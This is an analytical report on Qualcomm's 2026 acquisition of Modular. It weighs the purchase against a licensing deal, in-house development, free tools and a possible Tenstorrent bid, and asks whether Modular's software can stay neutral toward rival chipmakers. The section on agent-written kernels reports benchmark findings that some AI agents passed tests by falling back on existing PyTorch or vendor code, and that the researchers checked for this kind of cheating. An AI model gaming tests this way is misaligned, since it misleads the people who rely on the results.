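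Linux is the more ambitious comparison. It spread over many years as companies such as IBM paid engineers to improve it, which they could do without strengthening a competitor because no competitor owned it. It also resembled Unix closely enough that companies could keep using much of their software and their staff's skills. MAX's Python interface gives PyTorch users some of that familiarity, but Modular offers much less to a team with years of CUDA code.

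Qualcomm already supplies chips and drivers for a huge number of devices, an advantage Linux lacked in its early years. If it included Modular's software with every new Snapdragon chip, developers would have a large audience within a few years. Qualcomm would still need Google, Microsoft and the device makers to let apps use that software.

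## Why own Modular instead of licensing it, and can its software stay neutral?

Qualcomm could probably have obtained most of the software it needed without buying Modular. As the owner, it decides what Modular's engineers work on, can show them chips long before launch, and keeps a competitor from buying the company. But other chipmakers that want to use Modular's software now have to depend on a rival. Modular's record since the purchase is encouraging but short. In the first four months, it kept supporting Nvidia's and AMD's chips and opened much of its code.

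### Contracts, in-house work and free tools

Qualcomm and Modular engineers did most of the work of getting Gemma 4 running on the Cloud AI 100 Ultra before the purchase closed, so Qualcomm didn't have to own Modular to get that far. HTEC's port to Google's TPU also suggests that such work doesn't require ownership, since HTEC is an outside firm and Modular was "in a supporting role" (Modular).

A contract would also have been much cheaper. Suppose that Qualcomm had paid for 50 of Modular's engineers at $1 million each a year, which is a generous rate. The $3.1 billion it paid for the company would have covered them for decades:

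$3.1 billion ÷ $50 million a year = 62 years

This comparison is biased toward the contract because it leaves out Modular's products, its customers and any profit they bring in, all of which an owner would also get. Still, the gap is so large that only benefits a contract couldn't provide would justify buying Modular.

Qualcomm could instead have bought a minority stake. At the price it paid for the whole company, 20% of Modular would have cost about $620 million. AMD or Amazon could have bought stakes too, and other chipmakers would have found a company with several such shareholders much easier to trust. But Qualcomm would have had to share control, and Modular might still have been sold to someone else later.

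Qualcomm could also have spent more on its existing compiler and serving software. Modular took four and a half years to build its platform and had raised $380 million. Qualcomm could have spent twice that amount on its own version and still saved more than $2 billion. But a project of the same length starting in June 2026 would have finished around the end of 2030, more than a year after the end of fiscal 2029, the year Qualcomm set for its $15 billion data-center target.

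In-house software would also have supported only Qualcomm's chips, unless the company had hired people to write kernels for its competitors' chips. ABI Research contrasts the "horizontal, neutral layer" that Qualcomm gets from Modular with AMD's "vertical, captive stack" of software for its own GPUs.

Using free tools would have been the cheapest option. Qualcomm was already supporting Triton, and it could have put all its effort into making PyTorch, Triton and vLLM work well on its accelerators. Customers wouldn't have had to learn anything new. NAND Research's *Modular ModCon 2026* (2026) notes that Triton and PyTorch's compilers have more developers than Mojo, which has "far less production track record". Qualcomm needs to support these tools well anyway, because most of its potential customers use them. But it wouldn't have gained people who know how to build a fast compiler for an unusual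 chip, and it would still need that compiler with Triton.

### The reported talks with Tenstorrent

Qualcomm may also have considered buying a chip company. In mid-June 2026, about nine days before the Modular announcement, Bloomberg reported that Tenstorrent, an AI chip startup based in Toronto, had held early takeover talks with Intel and Qualcomm. Neither company had confirmed the talks, according to The Next Web's *Intel and Qualcomm circle Tenstorrent as the NVIDIA-alternative trade comes due*. *Qualcomm mulls taking over Jim Keller's Tenstorrent, report claims* (Shilov, 2026) gives the reported price as $8 billion to $10 billion, at least twice what Qualcomm offered for Modular.

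Tenstorrent makes accelerators and CPUs based on RISC-V, an open instruction set, and develops its own software for them. Its CEO, Jim Keller, helped design well-known processors for Apple, AMD, Intel and Tesla. Buying Tenstorrent would have given Qualcomm another family of accelerators to support when it already had several generations of its own on the way.

At a media event in Tokyo, Keller denied that Tenstorrent had been in acquisition talks with Qualcomm, according to *Qualcomm's Tenstorrent Deal Looks Less Likely* (Farooque, 2026). A few days earlier, *Tenstorrent's Jim Keller says startup will outpace Cerebras as AI chip competition* (Liang, 2026) had described him as courting Intel and Qualcomm for licensing deals and acquisitions. Both accounts could be accurate if the companies talked informally but never negotiated a takeover.

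In October, Tenstorrent, still led by Keller, raised $1.5 billion at a valuation of $6.2 billion, according to *Chip legend Jim Keller's Tenstorrent raises $1.5B to expand its open compute* (Wheatley, 2026). That valuation is more than a fifth below the low end of the reported takeover price, although buyers usually pay extra for control.

### Can AI agents write the kernels?

If AI agents can write good kernels for any chip, a chipmaker has less reason to pay billions for a team that writes them by hand. An agent can write a kernel, run it, read the errors and timings, and try again. Two studies from the summer of 2026 tested how well this works on chips other than Nvidia's GPUs.

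*KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gave agents up to 30 minutes to write a Triton kernel for each of 110 PyTorch operations. The researchers repeated the test on six hardware platforms: one from Nvidia, three from the Chinese chipmakers Moore Threads, Hygon and Iluvatar CoreX, and two whose makers they didn't name. They counted a kernel as correct only if it passed every test, and they also checked whether agents had cheated by calling an existing kernel.

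The table compares two of the agents. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, used the Opus 4.6 model, and AutoKernel, an agent designed to write kernels, used GLM-5.0. Speed is relative to PyTorch's standard version of the same operation on that platform and covers only the kernels each agent got right.

| Platform | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AutoKernel: correct | AutoKernel: speed |
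|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 92% | 0.86 | 87% | 1.00 |
| Moore Threads | 93% | 0.80 | 56% | 1.01 |
| Hygon | 88% | 0.87 | 64% | 0.99 |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 83% | 0.83 | 25% | 1.01 |
| Platform A | 89% | 0.18 | 53% | 0.82 |
| Platform B | 96% | 0.89 | 59% | 1.00 |

Claude Code wrote mostly correct kernels for every platform, but on Platform A they ran at less than a fifth of the speed of the standard kernels. That slowdown would cancel out any plausible saving from a cheaper chip. AutoKernel's kernels were usually fast when they worked, but three out of four didn't work on Iluvatar's chips.

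Claude Code also used 1.27 to 2.06 times as many tokens on the other platforms as on Nvidia's, but the extra tokens cost little. The whole study used more than 15 billion tokens and cost about $20,000, or roughly $1.33 per million tokens. At that average price, the 173 million tokens that Claude Code used on Platform A would cost about $230. Opus 4.6 probably cost more than the average model in the study, but even a bill several times as large would be far less than an engineer's salary.

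Some of the failures came from the chipmakers' compilers. Moore Threads' software repeatedly rejected kernels that mixed two sizes of integer, and Iluvatar's compiler sometimes hung or crashed. An agent may work around such a fault in one kernel, but somebody still has to fix the compiler, and Modular has people who are unusually good at that.

Agents have more trouble with the operations that matter most. When Zang and colleagues asked agents to write replacements for routines in Nvidia's cuBLAS library, 94% of Claude Code's kernels were correct, but they ran at about half the speed of Nvidia's. cuBLAS is a hard standard because engineers have spent years tuning it, but a customer leaving Nvidia would compare replacements against it.

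*Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to Qualcomm's situation. Agents had to write kernels for 30 operations taken from Alibaba's AI servers, to run on an unnamed accelerator from a company other than Nvidia. They had to use FlyDSL, a kernel language that had hardly appeared in their training data. Mojo is better known than FlyDSL but much rarer than CUDA or Triton.

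Opus 4.7 got 92% of the work right, and its typical kernel ran at 99% of the speed of the one Alibaba already used. The speed figure overstates how close it came, because the servers don't spend most of their time on the typical operation. The researchers also compared each kernel with the hardware's theoretical limit, giving more weight to operations that take up more of the servers' time. By that measure, GPT-5.5 led with 10.7% of the limit, and Opus 4.7 reached only 5.9%. Opus did fairly well when memory limited the speed, at a median of 21% of the limit, but reached only 0.9% when arithmetic did.

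Some agents also passed the tests without writing much of the code that ran. Qwen3.7-Max got 85% of its answers right, but only 44% of the running time was in FlyDSL kernels. Much of the rest was in existing PyTorch or vendor code. A chipmaker with a new accelerator can't rely on such code, because nobody has written it for that chip yet.

The researchers then built a specialized agent and gave it 298 files of reference kernels and 244 documents on optimization. In a case study, it raised the performance of a strong model's kernels from 28% to 42% of the hardware limit, and both of its attention kernels beat Alibaba's hand-tuned versions. So expert knowledge helps agents a great deal, at least on the few operations studied. Modular has published hundreds of thousands of lines of Mojo kernels that agents, including its competitors' agents, could learn from in the same way.

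Anthropic and OpenAI have since replaced the models used in both studies, so agents probably do better now. Agents will lower the value of writing kernels by hand, which is a large part of what Modular's engineers do, but they should make a reliable compiler more valuable, because an agent that tries hundreds of versions needs quick, accurate feedback on each one.

It is harder to say whether agents make Mojo itself more useful. If an agent can write a separate kernel for each chip for a few dollars, customers have less need for one language that covers all of them. But a team that uses one language can review and test its kernels the same way on every chip, and checking the code may become most of the work. Triton offers much of that benefit too, and agents' training data includes far more Triton code than Mojo code.

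### What Qualcomm gets as the owner

Owning Modular makes it easier for Qualcomm to keep its engineers, some of whom are hard to replace. One of these is Mostafa Hagog, who, according to Jon Peddie Research, used to run the Nvidia teams behind cuDNN and CUTLASS, a library for building matrix kernels. An independent Modular could have lost such people to Nvidia or an AI lab halfway through a contract. Qualcomm can't stop them from leaving either, but certain executives have a strong reason to stay because their stock comes with a four-year condition.

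A contract also couldn't have made Lattner Qualcomm's head of advanced AI software. In that role, he presumably has much more power over the company's overlapping compilers and tools than an outside supplier would. A supplier could have recommended dropping some of them, but the teams that built them would have had little reason to listen.

Qualcomm can also show Modular its chip plans earlier. It could have done this before under a confidentiality agreement, as chipmakers often do with suppliers, but it would probably have held back its most sensitive plans from an independent company that also worked with Nvidia and AMD. Now Modular's engineers can object to a feature that would be difficult to program while there is still time to change the chip.

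Licensing would also have left Modular in control of its own priorities. An independent Modular would have had good reason to put most of its engineers on the chips its customers use, which are mainly Nvidia's and AMD's. It had less reason to assign them to Qualcomm's chips, because Qualcomm had no large base of data-center customers. Qualcomm could have paid for a dedicated team, but Modular would still have decided what to put in the language and compiler that every chip depends on.

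Buying Modular also prevented a competitor from buying it. Qualcomm hasn't given this as a reason, but it was planning its data-center business around Modular's software, so a purchase by a competitor was a real risk. Nvidia had bought a similar company, OctoAI, in 2024 and closed its service to customers within weeks.

### Why other chipmakers might hesitate

Much of Modular's appeal came from its independence. On the day of the announcement, Constellation Research analyst Holger Mueller called the purchase a strategic move but said it was key for Modular to keep working across platforms "despite being owned by one of the players", according to the firm's *Qualcomm acquires Modular to add open software chops* (2026). Lattner had raised the same objection to Intel's oneAPI in 2025.

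Qualcomm's leaders described the combined company in different ways at the investor day. Amon bet that "open horizontal systems will win", meaning systems in which one layer works with many companies' products. Lattner had just told the same audience, "We're now a full-stack vertical AI solution company" (Qualcomm). A vertical company supplies everything from the chip to the software.

The two descriptions are compatible if Qualcomm sells complete systems and also lets competitors use the software. Lattner promised an open platform in the same speech. But a company with both aims has to choose between them whenever it is short of engineers. Qualcomm could hurt AMD without dropping support for its chips. If Modular's engineers spent three more months on Dragonfly before working on a new AMD GPU, MAX could run slowly on that GPU while customers were comparing it with Qualcomm's accelerator.

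Confidentiality is another difficulty. To have good software ready at launch, AMD would need to show Modular a new GPU in advance, and Modular's engineers now work for a competitor. The same worry about sharing confidential information with competitors held back OpenCL. Modular could assign AMD's work to a separate team, but that is hard for a company of about 150 people.

### Qualcomm's reasons to keep supporting rivals

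When the deal closed, Qualcomm promised that Modular's commitment to an open ecosystem would continue, with "leading performance" on CPUs, GPUs, NPUs and custom chips. Modular went further in August, saying it would keep supporting and optimizing for a broad range of hardware, including chips that compete directly with Qualcomm's. Both statements are clear, but neither sets a minimum speed or a deadline, and no outside body enforces them.

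Qualcomm's commercial interest is a better guarantee of neutrality for now. Even if Qualcomm reaches its target of about 5% of the data-center market, few developers would learn a platform that works only on its chips. They are much more likely to adopt the platform for the Nvidia GPUs they already have and then try a Qualcomm chip because switching takes little extra work.

Qualcomm has a stronger incentive to support Nvidia's chips than AMD's. It needs MAX to run well on Nvidia's chips because it will find its customers among the people using them. AMD is competing for the same customers, those who want a second supplier, so Qualcomm gains less when Modular makes AMD's GPUs faster. Qualcomm's incentive to support any rival could also weaken if its own market share became large.

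Some chip companies have continued to work with Modular so far. AMD took part in Modular's August conference, and NAND Research thinks AMD may see Modular as a complement to its own software instead of a replacement. The head of d-Matrix, a startup that makes inference chips, praised its partnership with Modular in Modular's announcement. Support for Google's and Amazon's chips is weaker evidence of trust, since Modular and HTEC could add it without Google or Amazon depending on Modular.

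### What is open, and under what license?

If Qualcomm did neglect competitors' chips, outsiders could continue some of Modular's work themselves. How much depends on the license of each part.

| Part | Status | What outsiders could do |
|---|---|---|
| Mojo compiler, tools and standard library | Apache 2.0 license with LLVM exceptions | Change it, sell products based on it or start their own version |
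| MAX kernels | Source code public since 2025 | Study and adapt them for other chips |
| Rest of MAX | Modular's own license, with some source code published in October | Use it on any maker's chips, within the license's terms |
| Modular Cloud | A service from Modular | Move to another service |

Mojo is the best protected part of Modular's software. Modular's *Mojo🔥 is now open source!* (2026) announced the release of the whole language on August 18. The Apache license is irrevocable, so Qualcomm can't withdraw versions already released, though it could stop publishing new ones. The license also covers the patents that a contributor's code relies on, which matters more than usual because patent licensing is one of Qualcomm's main businesses. The LLVM exceptions let companies distribute programs compiled with Mojo without attaching license notices.

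MAX has weaker protection. In August, Modular removed the limits on which devices customers could use with MAX. It also promised to make MAX "source-available", which means people can read the code but the license may still restrict what they do with it. At the time, developers who customized MAX's kernels or models still needed a compiler that Modular had built for them.

Techzine, citing The Register, wrote before the release that companies would have to trust Qualcomm not to steer Mojo's development, and that the open-source plans would be an important test. Modular passed that test quickly, and in September it also began accepting outside changes to the compiler, which it had said in August it hoped to do by the end of the year. Qualcomm deserves credit for not stopping Modular from opening the compiler, but these steps are only weak evidence of Qualcomm's intentions, because Modular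 had planned them before the deal.

Jon Peddie Research asked why Qualcomm didn't give Mojo to the Khronos Group, which maintains OpenCL and SYCL. Modular argues that small teams design better languages than committees do. That may well be true, and Lattner's experience with OpenCL supports it, but keeping Mojo in-house leaves Qualcomm's employees in charge of what goes into the language.

Two of Lattner's earlier projects, LLVM and Swift, both had open licenses and Apple as a sponsor, but their results were quite different. Apple hired him in 2005 and paid for much of LLVM's development, and Google, Intel, AMD and Nvidia came to use and contribute to it. Apple made Swift open source in 2015, and it runs on Linux and Windows, but most people still use it to write apps for Apple's devices. LLVM became neutral because many companies employed engineers who worked on it, and Mojo doesn't yet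 have that kind of support.

Modular's releases since July have shown no sign that it is neglecting Nvidia or AMD. Version 26.5, from August, added Nemotron-H, a family of Nvidia models (Modular). The MAX code that Modular published in October covered Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs before Qualcomm's Dragonfly chips. But much of this work must have begun before the purchase. A better test will come in 2027, when Modular's engineers will have to divide their time between the AI250 and new chips from Nvidia and AMD.

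### Codeplay, Nod.ai and OctoAI

Other chipmakers have bought companies like Modular, though much smaller ones. In June 2022, Intel agreed to buy Codeplay, a Scottish company that specialized in SYCL. That December, Codeplay released free plug-ins that let Intel's oneAPI compiler produce code for Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs. In 2023, it ended support for its own SYCL compiler and directed users to Intel's. Support for other makers' chips continued and even improved, but as part of an Intel product.

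In October 2023, AMD bought Nod.ai, a leading contributor to IREE, the open-source compiler based on MLIR. Nod.ai's SHARK software could run models on GPUs from several makers, but under AMD the team's newer serving software focused on AMD's data-center GPUs. IREE can still produce code for Nvidia's GPUs and other chips, partly because Google started the project and other companies also work on it.

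OctoAI's customers fared worst. The company sold a service that ran AI models. Nvidia bought OctoAI in September 2024, and the service closed at the end of October. OctoAI's founders had also created TVM, an open-source compiler for many kinds of chip. TVM continued because it belonged to the Apache Software Foundation and had contributors outside the company.

In all three cases, the open-source code kept its support for other makers' chips, while the engineers and commercial products shifted toward the buyer's chips. If Modular follows the same pattern, Mojo will remain widely available, but the tuned kernels for AMD's newest GPUs will be among the first to deteriorate. Modular Cloud customers who rely on a mix of chips would also be at risk.

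Intel's purchase is the closest precedent because Intel was in much the same position as Qualcomm. It sold few GPUs to data centers and needed to attract developers who were already using Nvidia's, whereas Nvidia had little to gain from helping customers use other companies' chips. Intel kept supporting its rivals' GPUs, but few developers adopted oneAPI for generative AI. Qualcomm may likewise find it easier to keep Modular's software neutral than to get enough people to use it.
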